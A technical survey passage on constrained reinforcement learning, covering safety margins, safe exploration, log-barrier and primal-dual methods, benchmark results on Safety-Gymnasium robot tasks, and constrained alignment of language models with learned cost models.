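With a single constraint, accepting slightly less reward can sometimes remove the need for a tolerance on the constraint. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a method of this kind, which finds near-optimal deterministic policies under one limit on expected cost, one almost-sure limit or one anytime limit. The method does not cover chance constraints or several constraints at once.

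McMahan and Zhu, whose earlier algorithm covered anytime and almost-sure limits, showed that a tolerance helps only when the costs are not too large. The knapsack problem shows why. If all the weights are whole numbers, a policy that exceeds the limit by at most 0.5 does not exceed it at all, so the approximation algorithm solves the problem exactly. However, its running time grows with the size of the weights, and a weight with 30 digits would make it too slow to be practical. If the running time depended only on the number of digits, the algorithm would quickly solve an NP-hard problem.

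The number of constraints also has to stay small. McMahan proves that if it grows as a power of the problem's size, even finding a policy within ε of every budget is NP-hard for any ε. Limits on expected cost with randomised policies are an exception, because a linear program can handle any number of them.

If an algorithm can exceed its budget by up to ε, giving it a budget of B − ε keeps any policy it returns within B. But the reward guarantee is then relative only to the best policy for the smaller budget, which may earn much less than the best policy for B or may not exist.

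## Tightening the threshold to avoid any violation

A designer who cannot accept any violation can train against a stricter threshold than the real one. If the requirement is V_1(π) ≥ θ_1, the learner uses θ_1 + Δ instead. A policy that appears to meet the raised threshold meets the real one, provided that the estimate of V_1(π) is at most Δ too high. Δ must also cover any solver error.

For the can-collecting robot with its limit of 0.5 rescues, a margin of 0.1 means training with a limit of 0.4. Starting from a low battery, the best policy then earns 15.76 instead of 15.89.

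### The price of a margin

Raising the threshold by a margin Δ lowers the best reward by at most λ_Δ Δ, where λ_Δ is the best multiplier for the problem with the raised threshold. This follows from the earlier bound on how much a tolerance can increase the best reward. Granting a tolerance of Δ turns the raised-threshold problem back into the original one, and by that bound it adds at most λ_Δ Δ to the best reward.

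The multiplier of the original problem, λ*, gives a lower bound instead. Each further unit of margin reduces the return by at least as much as the one before, so the total loss is at least λ*Δ. A designer who trains without a margin and multiplies the resulting λ* by a planned margin may underestimate the loss. For the robot, the two multipliers are equal because the trade-off is linear all the way down to zero rescues.

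Zuo and colleagues bound the price in a way that shows the role of the Slater constant ζ. Take the policy π' that exceeds the threshold by ζ, follow it with probability Δ/ζ, and follow the optimal constrained policy π* otherwise. This mixture exceeds the threshold by at least Δ, and it loses

(Δ/ζ) × (V_0(π*) − V_0(π')).

The best policy for the raised threshold loses no more than that. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the two totals of the main reward differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)).

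Tightening the threshold therefore reduces the reward substantially when ζ is small. In the earlier one-step task with a bold and a cautious action, ζ was 0.01 and the best policy earned 0.5. A margin of 0.005 forces the agent to be cautious three-quarters of the time and halves its reward. A margin of 0.01 reduces the reward to zero, and no policy can meet a larger one. If a designer forbids an event outright, ζ is 0 and the threshold cannot be tightened at all.

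The loss stays within ε if Δ is at most εζ(1 − γ), and the analysis of Vaswani and colleagues uses a margin of this order. With ε = 1, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 10, this bound is about 0.1, while values range up to 100. The learner must therefore estimate the auxiliary total to within about 0.1% of the range, even though it may lose 1% of the range in main reward.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

A margin of this kind protects the policy that the learner returns, which is enough if all the training happens in a simulator. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) work in that setting in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*. They raise the thresholds in the linear program over occupancy measures and solve it with a primal-dual method that draws one transition at a time from the simulator. The algorithm returns the average of its occupancy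 estimates, and the user can compute a single policy from that average.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* proves that the number of samples needed to learn a policy with zero violation and a reward within ε of the optimum grows like 1/ε². The best earlier result was 1/ε⁵. Halving ε thus takes 4 times as many samples instead of 32. The guarantee does not cover the intermediate policies produced during training.

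A robot that learns in a real building needs safe exploration, which *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) defines as the property that every policy in the training sequence meets all the constraints. The paper compares several methods that improve a parameterised policy by following an estimated gradient. The table shows how the number of samples grows as the permitted loss of reward, ε, shrinks.

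| What meets the constraints | Samples | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The average over training, to within ε | 1/ε³ | yes |
| The average over training, exactly | 1/ε⁴ | no |
| The last policy | 1/ε¹⁴ | yes |
| Every policy during training, with high probability | 1/ε⁶ | no |

The third row concerns a different class of policies, so its exponent is not directly comparable with the others. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (2022), in the second row, applies the same kind of tightening to parameterised policies. Moving from its guarantee to safe exploration multiplies the bound by 1/ε², which is 100 for ε = 0.1.

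Even safe exploration limits only expected totals. If the limit on crashes is 1%, a drone that follows feasible policies for 10,000 training flights can still crash about 100 times.

### Starting from a known safe policy

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot be sure that its first policy is safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore assume that the designer can supply a policy that exceeds the threshold, such as an existing controller. Before each episode, their algorithm takes these steps:

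1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from all earlier episodes.
2. Raise the estimated main reward of every state-action pair and lower its estimated auxiliary reward. Make both changes larger for pairs with little data.
3. Compute the known safe policy's auxiliary total from these pessimistic estimates. If this total uses up half or more of the policy's true margin, run the safe policy again.
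4. Otherwise, use a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic auxiliary total meets the threshold.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode meets the threshold. The total reward lost over K episodes grows like √K. The bound on this loss is inversely proportional to the safe policy's margin, so a controller that barely meets the threshold is a poor starting point.

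The agent can only rarely try an unfamiliar action, because such actions have a high pessimistic cost. In a problem with two states, three actions, ten steps per episode, 100 million episodes, δ = 0.05 and a safe policy with a margin of 0.5, an untried action has a pessimistic cost of about 113, although no real cost exceeds 1. The agent must repeat the safe policy for at least 20 million episodes before it explores, and when exploration begins, it can take an untried action with a probability of roughly 0.2%. The constants behind these figures come from a worst-case proof, and a practical version would have to use much smaller ones.

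### Margins that shrink over time

When the designer knows that some policy exceeds the threshold by a certain amount, but not which one, Liu and colleagues use a primal-dual method with a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. The margin may at first be too large for any policy to meet. The method can still run because it only has to find the best policy for a combined reward, and an impossible threshold just makes the multiplier rise faster.

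Early policies can break the limit under this method. The total violation stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of episodes, but this total is a signed sum, so later episodes can offset early violations.

Zuo and colleagues rule out such cancelling and do not need a known safe policy. Their margin shrinks roughly like 1/t^(1/6) in episode t, much more slowly than 1/√t. When the number of episodes grows a million-fold, their margin falls by a factor of about 10, whereas a 1/√t margin falls by a factor of about 1,000.

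The rate at which the margin shrinks comes from looking at each source of error separately. The effect of the starting policy shrinks as 1/t^(1/2) and the error from the updates as 1/t^(1/3). Sampling error and the effect of the entropy term that steadies the policy shrink more slowly, as 1/t^(1/6). A margin that shrinks no faster than 1/t^(1/6) can eventually cover all of these errors in every episode. Before that point the agent may violate the constraint, but the number of such episodes does not grow with the length of training.

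The bound on the average loss of reward shrinks at the same slow rate as the margin, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. In experiments on random problems with 20 states, the theoretical margin was too large to be useful, so Zuo and colleagues multiplied it by 0.00001. Violations stayed close to zero, while two other primal-dual methods oscillated and kept accumulating them. Because the margin was so small, the entropy term and a similar term for the multiplier probably explain much of this result. When Zuo and colleagues removed those terms, their method oscillated too.

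### Log barriers

A log barrier keeps the policy away from the threshold by changing the objective. The learner maximises

B(π) = V_0(π) + η Σ_i log(V_i(π) − θ_i),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a policy approaches a threshold from the inside, so the maximum always lies strictly within the feasible set.

In the two-state example with a threshold of 0, the maximum is at V_1 = η. With η = 0.05, the agent stays on the left with probability 0.8125 and earns 0.35, compared with 0.4 for the optimal constrained policy.

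With one constraint and no restriction on the policies, the loss in reward is never more than η. If m is the margin at the maximum, the ratio η/m acts as the Lagrange multiplier for a threshold raised by m, so the margin reduces the reward by at most (η/m) × m = η. Choosing η therefore limits the loss in advance, while the margin is determined by the optimization. In the one-step task with ζ = 0.01, η = 0.05 gives a margin of only 0.001 and reduces the reward by 0.05. The disadvantage is that the learner has to measure such a small margin accurately.

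The algorithm that Ni and Kamgarpour analyse runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the totals and their gradients, and moves the policy's parameters a short way along the gradient of B. Each constraint's term in that gradient is divided by the current margin, so close to a threshold this term dominates and pushes the policy away from it. The step must also be short enough that the policy cannot jump across the threshold.

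The method needs neither a simulator nor a separate update for the multipliers, and its guarantee covers the last policy as well as the policies leading to it. But it must start from a feasible policy. It also assumes that, near the edge of the feasible set, some change of parameters improves all the nearly violated constraints at once. Two opposed constraints with very little room between them would break this assumption.

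### A log barrier for human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from people's judgments of its outputs. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a log-barrier method for this setting. Helpfulness is the main reward, and each kind of harmlessness is an auxiliary reward. The learner receives yes-or-no answers rather than numerical values for these rewards.

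Each round has three steps:

1. Generate a batch of responses with the current policy and ask evaluators whether each is harmless enough. Convert the share of positive answers into an estimate of the margin, and subtract an allowance for error.
2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, generate a second response to each prompt with the same random seed, and ask which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmless. Use a new direction for every pair. The answers together give estimates of the gradients.
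3. Move along the gradient of the barrier, by a step short enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

The shared seed reduces noise, because the two responses are identical until the policies choose different words. Evaluators also see the responses of the slightly changed policies, so Chen and colleagues require those policies to be feasible too. Ni and Kamgarpour's definition covers only the main sequence of policies.

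When ε is small, the proof requires about 1/ε⁶ responses, the same rate as with numerical rewards, and about 1/ε⁸ human judgments. Most of these are used to measure the margins. A margin can be as small as a multiple of ε, and the gradient divides by it, so its estimate has to be accurate to about ε². That takes 1/ε⁴ responses in each of about 1/ε² rounds.

The margin the theorem guarantees shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. In the best case, it falls from about 8% of η with one constraint to about 0.001% with three.

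Chen and colleagues compared their method with a primal-dual method that guarantees feasibility only on average. The first test was a random CMDP with six states, three actions and three constraints. The best feasible reward was 5.31, and both methods started from a feasible policy with a reward of 3.87.

| Method | Noise in the judgments | Infeasible policies | Worst margin | Final shortfall in reward |
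|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | low | 0% | +0.081 | 0.58 |
| Log barrier | high | 0% | +0.127 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | low | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | high | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0.18 |

The log barrier achieved about 60% of the possible improvement with low noise and 35% with high noise, compared with 94% and 87% for the primal-dual method. The slightly changed policies also stayed feasible. More data would narrow the gap, since doubling the number of response pairs reduced the shortfall from 0.58 to 0.48.

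The primal-dual violations were frequent but small. All the thresholds were 3, so the worst policy in the main sequence missed by about 6%, and all of them would have passed with a tolerance of 0.2. Whether the log barrier is worth its drawbacks depends on whether such shortfalls do any harm.

The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, and trained only eight of its parameters. Other models simulated the human judgments. The log barrier raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but its estimated margin was negative in 43.5% of rounds. Its feasible policies alone still averaged 2.86.

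The smallest estimated margin under the log barrier was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation is still possible. In both tests, the allowances for error came from the scatter in the data, not from the constants in the theorem. The results are therefore evidence that the design works, but the formal guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

### Safer policies give less data about danger

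*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in agents that must satisfy a condition at every step. Such an agent learns a function that estimates how soon a violation will follow from each state. As its policy improves, the agent encounters fewer violations, so the estimates become less reliable and the policy may become less safe again.

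Their theory relates the error to the number of steps before the first violation. The more this number varies, the larger their bound on the relative error, and under some assumptions it varies more for safer policies. In their example, a random walk moves right with probability p and otherwise left, and a violation occurs when it gets L steps to the right of its start. The mean time to a violation is L/(2p − 1), and the variance is 4p(1 − p)L/(2p − 1)³. (Their appendix mistakenly has L² in place of L, but this doesn't affect the argument.) For L = 10, a walk with p = 0.9 takes 12.5 steps on average to reach a violation, with a standard deviation of 2.7. A safer walk with p = 0.6 takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35.

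The theorem concerns relative error, which matters less for a limit on an expected total because the margin has to cover the absolute error. That error falls as the policy gets safer. If a designer estimates a crash rate from 1,000 episodes, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points when the true rate is 1%, and about 0.03 points when it is 0.01%. The paradox seems most serious when the limit is close to zero, or when a neural network has to recognise dangerous states from very few examples.

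Yang and colleagues address this with a second policy, trained to cause violations while staying similar to the main one. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, the second policy collects half of the data, and the total amount stays the same. The algorithm then reweights its data by how likely the main policy would have been to take the same actions.

In most of the 14 simulated robot tasks, the second policy increased the share of violations in the training data about tenfold. The safety estimates became more accurate in the four tasks where Yang and colleagues checked them. In one navigation task, the main policy's unsafe steps fell from 0.61 to 0.09 per episode, while its reward fell only from 26.5 to 25.8. For a hopping robot, unsafe steps fell from 2.23 to 0.33. Using the second policy much more often, or letting it differ too much from the main one, made the main policy less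 safe.

This remedy involves breaking the limits on purpose, so it is the opposite of safe exploration. Yang and colleagues intend it only for simulators, where a crash does no damage. For real-world training, they suggest combining it with methods that learn a model of the environment and confine the violations to that model.

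## How well trained agents keep to their limits

Neural networks break several assumptions behind the earlier theorems. A network can represent only some policies, and adjusting it to act better in one state changes its behaviour in others. The occupancy measures it can produce generally don't form a polytope, so a learner can get stuck at a poor policy and strong duality may not hold exactly. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out whether a neural network agent meets the threshold.

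### Constrained policy optimization and PPO-Lagrangian

Two older algorithms still serve as the standard comparison. Joshua Achiam and colleagues published the first, constrained policy optimization (CPO), in 2017. In each round, CPO runs the current policy π and estimates how much each action would raise or lower the expected totals. Then, among the policies close to π, it looks for the one with the highest predicted main reward whose predicted auxiliary total meets the threshold. A policy is close to π if the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which grows as two probability distributions move apart, is at most a small number κ. These close policies form the trust region.

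The prediction is slightly wrong because it uses the states that π visits, and the new policy π' visits somewhat different ones. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restate the inequality that CPO uses to limit this error. If π' meets the threshold according to the prediction, the inequality implies

V_1(π') ≥ θ_1 − √(2κ) γa/(1 − γ)².

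The quantity a is the largest change across all states, in either direction, in the expected auxiliary total when π' chooses one action in a state and π chooses all later ones.

The last term works like a tolerance that depends on the step size. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, it equals 1,400a. If each unsafe step counts as 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so the bound rules out nothing once a is above about 0.07. Even with a = 0.01, it allows the total to exceed the limit by 14, while the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 corresponds to a discounted total of only about 2.5. CPO also estimates the advantages from samples and solves each step approximately. The bound explains why small steps help, but it can't guarantee that a particular trained agent keeps to its limit.

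If π is far outside the feasible set, the trust region may contain no policy that meets the threshold. CPO then takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.

The second algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, was among those Ray and colleagues tested when they introduced Safety Gym in 2019. It combines the primal-dual method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps policy changes small by clipping the objective and needs much less computation than CPO. Unlike CPO, it has no bound on the violation in each update, and its costs tend to swing around the limit, as in the two-state example. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) identify this oscillation as the main practical problem with Lagrangian methods, and approximation error and heavy computation as the problems with CPO.

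### How papers decide that a limit has been met

Most recent studies use Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym that Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. In its navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In its velocity tasks, a simulated animal or humanoid earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. A low cost in these tasks therefore means that the robot kept to the speed limit, but it may still have fallen over.

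The most common cost limit is still 25 per episode, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses 5 for the velocity tasks, 20 for reaching goals, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. A button-pressing robot with an average cost of 37 would meet the limit in that study but exceed the limit in most others.

Studies also differ in what they compare with the limit. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), which is included in the table, sets a limit on how often walking robots fall. *CSPO* divides training into 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each.

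| Study | Training runs per task | Cost compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| *CSPO* | 5 | interquartile mean over the last 100 epochs |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 | mean over tests with 10 random seeds |
| Daneshmand and colleagues | 10 | mean over the last 5% of training |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | mean after training |

An interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This makes sense for rewards, where one lucky run can distort a comparison, but for safety it can discard the run that matters most. If four training runs end with a cost of 20 and the fifth with a cost of 200, the ordinary mean is 56 and the interquartile mean is 20.

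Using ten seeds to test the policy from a single training run shows how that policy behaves in new situations, but an engineer who repeats the training will get another policy, which may be less safe.

Sun and colleagues also switch off the policy's randomness for the final tests, so it always takes its preferred action. This can change the totals a lot. On a task where a robot runs in circles, the agent's total reward was about 47 during training and 96 in the tests. Their humanoid's average cost was about 24 during training and 6 in the tests. The deterministic version was safer here, but the constrained problem gives no reason to expect that in general, so an agent has to be tested in the form in which it will be deployed.

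None of the four studies states a tolerance, so a mean cost of 24.9 passes and one of 25.1 fails, even though the uncertainty is often much larger than that difference. In one task in the *CSPO* experiments, PPO-Lagrangian passes with a cost of 24.1 ± 4.7.

### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

*CSPO* presents an algorithm of the same name, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian that reacts faster to violations. When the cost is above the limit, the algorithm adds a correction to the multiplier. This correction is proportional to the violation and inversely proportional to the squared length of the cost gradient, which measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network. The correction therefore pushes the policy harder where the cost responds weakly. It is zero for feasible policies, so it doesn't change the solutions of the original problem.

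CSPO and eleven other algorithms were tested on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian. The last two columns give the average number of violations during training, meaning epochs whose average cost was above the limit.

| Task | Final cost, CSPO | Final cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Violations, CSPO | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.7 | 22.0 | 66 | 112 |
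| PointButton | 24.4 | 24.1 | 104 | 83 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 | 26.8 | 117 | 141 |
| CarButton | 23.4 | 25.8 | 116 | 214 |
| Ant | 24.5 | 24.3 | 123 | 122 |
| Humanoid | 18.0 | 25.5 | 101 | 140 |
| HalfCheetah | 15.5 | 24.6 | 40 | 110 |
| Hopper | 7.1 | 22.6 | 13 | 83 |
| Swimmer | 4.8 | 30.5 | 20 | 28 |

CSPO meets the limit in all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian, the older method, meets it in five. Three of PPO-Lagrangian's four failures exceed the limit by no more than 2, so with a tolerance of 2 it would fail only on Swimmer.

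Violation counts can also overstate how many policies are infeasible. An epoch contains about 20 full-length episodes, so its average cost is noisy, and a policy whose true expected cost is 24 will exceed the limit of 25 in many epochs by chance. Primal-dual methods can produce policies this close to the limit because they are designed to steer towards it.

After a violation on PointGoal, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to get back under the limit, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian. On Ant, the figures were 5.2 and 14.0. Even the faster recoveries took tens of thousands of steps, which matters if the agent trains on a real machine.

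CSPO has an extra parameter that sets the strength of the correction, and its developers used one value for the navigation tasks and another for the running tasks. An automatic rule for choosing the parameter controlled costs about as well as those values, but didn't consistently improve the reward.

Hazra and colleagues instead act before the cost reaches the limit. Their method gives the policy a small bonus for staying below the limit, and the bonus turns smoothly into a penalty once the cost is too high. The bonus levels off as the margin grows, to stop the agent from giving up the task for ever more safety.

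Feasible constraint policy optimization (FCPO), the method of Sun and colleagues, handles the case in which CPO's step has no solution. It lets each update miss the threshold by some amount, in effect giving each update its own tolerance, and adds a penalty proportional to that amount. The penalty does not change the best policy as long as the penalty factor is at least the largest optimal multiplier. The bound on the violation is CPO's bound plus the amount by which the update missed the threshold.

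FCPO had a mean cost below 25 in six of eight tasks, compared with four for CPO and three for each of the other algorithms. It also earned the highest reward in all eight. It failed on the two tasks in which a robot must reach goals, with costs of 29.8 and 31.4. Every algorithm in the study failed on one of these, PointGoal, whereas CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian both passed it in the *CSPO* experiments.

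The spread of the costs matters at least as much as the mean. On a task where a car drives in circles, FCPO's mean cost was 16.1 with a standard deviation of 31.0. Costs can't be negative, so at least one test run must have had a cost of about 70 or more, nearly three times the limit. On a similar task, CPO had a mean of 15.0 and a standard deviation of 59.2, so at least one run must have exceeded 200. Both agents pass, but they resemble the erratic policy described earlier.

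Results for the same algorithm don't always carry over between studies. CPO's cost on PointGoal was about 26.5 in Sun and colleagues' tests and 26.9 in *CSPO*, but on Humanoid it was 0.2 in the first and 18.3 in the second. The studies differ in how they train and test, so a ranking from one is weak evidence about how an algorithm will do elsewhere.

### A limit on falls

Daneshmand and colleagues tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on a requirement that is easier to interpret. Three simulated robots had to move forward without falling: HalfCheetah, which moves in two dimensions, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. Each fall had a cost of 1, and the limit was 0.05 per episode. A fall ends the episode, so the limit allows at most a 5% probability of falling.

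They also tried a second cost signal, which added 1 for every step the robot spent outside a safe region around its normal upright posture, with a limit of 5 per episode. Falls weren't logged directly in these runs, so Daneshmand and colleagues reconstructed the ranges in the last column from episode lengths.

| Robot | Algorithm | Episodes ending in a fall (limit 5%) | Total falls in training, fall signal | Total falls in training, region signal |
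|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | CPO | 0.7% | 17 | 5 to 312 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO-Lagrangian | 0.1% | 9 | 5 to 316 |
| Ant | CPO | 10.3% | 838 | 11,119 to 19,078 |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 32.6% | 3,586 | 8,384 to 16,296 |
| Go1 | CPO | 95.6% | 37,364 | 66,747 to 82,746 |
| Go1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 37.7% | 12,859 | 10,208 to 26,203 |

With the fall signal, both algorithms met the limit on HalfCheetah but exceeded it on the other two robots, by factors of 2 to 19. The largest excess was for CPO on Go1, where the robot fell in nearly every episode. During training, it fell more often with CPO than with ordinary PPO, which had no constraint.

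The region signal gave a more worrying result on Ant. Both algorithms met the limit, averaging 4.2 and 3.5 steps outside the region, yet they fell at least 8,384 times. CPO fell at least 13 times as often as it had with the fall signal. A likely reason is that a fall ends the episode and so stops the cost from growing, which is the problem noted earlier with costs for near misses. An Ant that falls four steps after leaving the region has a total cost of only 4, which is within the limit.

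Daneshmand and colleagues compared these algorithms with their own method, SafeExplorer, which hands control to a separate recovery controller whenever the robot leaves the safe region. The main policy learns from reward only on the steps it controlled, but it also learns to imitate the recovery controller's actions in successful recoveries. With SafeExplorer, HalfCheetah fell 15 times, Ant 866 times and Go1 830 times, and the method earned the highest reward on all three. With the constrained algorithms and the region signal, Ant fell at least 9 times as often and Go1 at least 12 times as often. With CPO and the fall signal, Ant fell about as often as with SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward.

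SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 on the three robots, relative to ordinary PPO. However, SafeExplorer starts with an already trained recovery controller, and these factors leave out the falls that occurred while training it. When Daneshmand and colleagues count those falls against a single run, the factors drop to 21, 2 and 3. They rise again if several runs share one controller.

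A poor controller can also do harm. On a fourth robot, a two-legged walker, a controller that saved the robot in 97% of the cases where it was about to fall cut the number of falls to about a quarter, while one that saved it in 72% of them roughly tripled the number of falls.

Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms failed for reasons other than poor tuning. Their evidence seems weak, since they used only one fall limit and one group of settings per algorithm. It is also unclear whether a single policy could have met the limit after that much training. When they switched off the recovery controller, SafeExplorer's own policies fell 0.12 times per episode on Ant and 0.39 times on Go1. Both figures are above 0.05, and the second is about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's. Some of SafeExplorer's advantage therefore comes from its second controller, and we can infer little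 from it about how well the other algorithms handle constraints.

### Limits on harm in language models

Language models have a similar problem, since a model trained to help with every request will sometimes help with a harmful one. Dai and colleagues introduced the best-known constrained approach, Safe RLHF, in 2023. It uses people's judgments to train a reward model that scores how helpful a response is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is.

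Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the problem as

maximise E[r_0(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where x is a prompt, y is the response, c is the learned cost and τ is its limit. The KL term keeps the new model π close to the model it started from, π_ref, and β sets how closely. This is a CMDP with a single step. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, the auxiliary reward is −c and the threshold is −τ. Safe RLHF solves it with a primal-dual method.

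Li and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with other methods on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from 2024. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, to judge the responses. The third row shows their own method.

| Method | Win rate, helpful | Win rate, harmless | Learned reward | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
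| Inferred constraint | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Safe RLHF did much better than PPO on harmlessness. It also did better on helpfulness, which is odd because a constraint can't raise the best achievable reward. The PPO run was probably further from its optimum, so we can't tell from the table how much the constraint reduces helpfulness.

The last two rows have almost the same learned cost, but their harmlessness win rates differ by 5.6 percentage points. Without error bars it is hard to know how much of the gap is noise, but the gap suggests that the learned cost captures only part of what the judge considers harmful.

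An agent can also meet a limit on average cost while giving many unsafe responses. Li and colleagues model safety labels by assuming that people judge a response with cost c to be unsafe with probability 1/(1 + e^(−c)), which is about 5% for a cost of −3. But if half the responses have a cost of −8 and half a cost of +2, the average is also −3, and people would judge 44% of the responses unsafe. Very harmless answers to easy prompts can offset harmful answers to difficult ones. Markov's inequality, which limited how often a robot could exceed its budget, doesn't apply here because these costs can be negative. A limit on the average probability of an unsafe judgment would exclude this case.

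Several later methods change how the constraint works:

- HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee. It builds on the Seldonian framework, in which an algorithm returns a solution only if a test on separate data shows, with a confidence that the user chooses, that the constraint holds.
- SafeDPO (2025) solves the constrained problem by supervised learning on the preference data, without a reinforcement learning stage.
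- RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

The Seldonian test amounts to a safety margin that depends on the data. If the limit is 0 and the test uses 1,000 responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 3, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 0.16 above the measured average. A model with a measured average cost of −0.2 passes, but one with −0.1 is rejected even though it appears to meet the limit. This protects against an unlucky sample of responses, but not against a cost model that scores harmful responses as harmless, because the test relies on that model's scores.

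Chittepu and colleagues apply the constraint when the model generates text, without changing its parameters. They score each response by r_0 − λc and choose λ on a small set of prompts. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the right value. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often. The first has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the second has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, the limit is 0 and β is 1. With λ = 0, the best policy gives the first response 73% of the time, for an average cost of 0.46. With λ = 0.5, both responses score 1.5, so the policy gives each half the time and the average cost is 0.

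Chittepu and colleagues got their best results by generating several responses and returning the one with the highest score. These results came close to those of methods that retrain the model. In the example, however, the two scores are tied, so the average cost would depend on how the software breaks ties. The choice of λ also relies on the test prompts being similar to the ones users will send. For methods that adjust the choice of each word, Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as a heuristic that doesn't exactly enforce the limit.

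Companies deploy the last model from training, which the standard primal-dual guarantees don't cover. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, therefore update both the policy and the multipliers using a prediction of the next step, which damps their oscillation. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if policies are unrestricted, but only that it ends up near the best one if the policy is a neural network. The remaining distance depends on the estimation error and on what the network can represent.

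### When the safety signal is wrong

All of these methods enforce the limit on a learned cost. If the cost model is wrong, an agent can meet its limit and still be unsafe. This error is hard to measure in language models because nobody knows the true cost of a response. In Safety-Gymnasium the true cost is known, so Li and colleagues used it to test how well agents do when they learn the cost from comparisons.

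The table gives the true average cost after training for three groups of agents. The first group used PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. The second learned its cost with the standard model that Safe RLHF uses, and the third learned it with the paper's own method.

| Task | Limit | True cost known | Standard learned cost | Li and colleagues' learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
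| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

Agents trained with the standard learned cost converged to policies that satisfied the learned constraint, but their true cost exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, by 20% to 35% in the three navigation tasks. Agents with access to the true cost stayed close to the limit, so most of the excess seems to come from using the learned cost.

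Agents can also stay too far below the limit. Another method in the study, which classifies steps as safe or unsafe, produced an agent with a cost of only 4.3 on the button task, where the limit was 40. The agent was so cautious that its reward was negative.

Li and colleagues trace the first kind of error to the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers one course of behaviour to another at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their costs. Once d is large, increasing it hardly changes the probability. Training therefore teaches the model which of two outcomes is worse but little about how much worse, and a limit on expected cost depends on the size of that difference.

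For example, suppose that 90% of a robot's runs cost 10 and the other 10% cost 210. The true average is 30, well over a limit of 20. A cost model could give the good runs a score of −2 and the bad ones a score of +5, where scores above 0 mean unsafe. These scores would rank every pair and classify every run correctly, yet their average would be −1.3, which meets the learned limit of 0. The average would exceed 0 only if the bad runs scored above 18. Raising their score from 5 to 18 improves the fit to each safety label by less than 0.007, so training would do very little to raise it.

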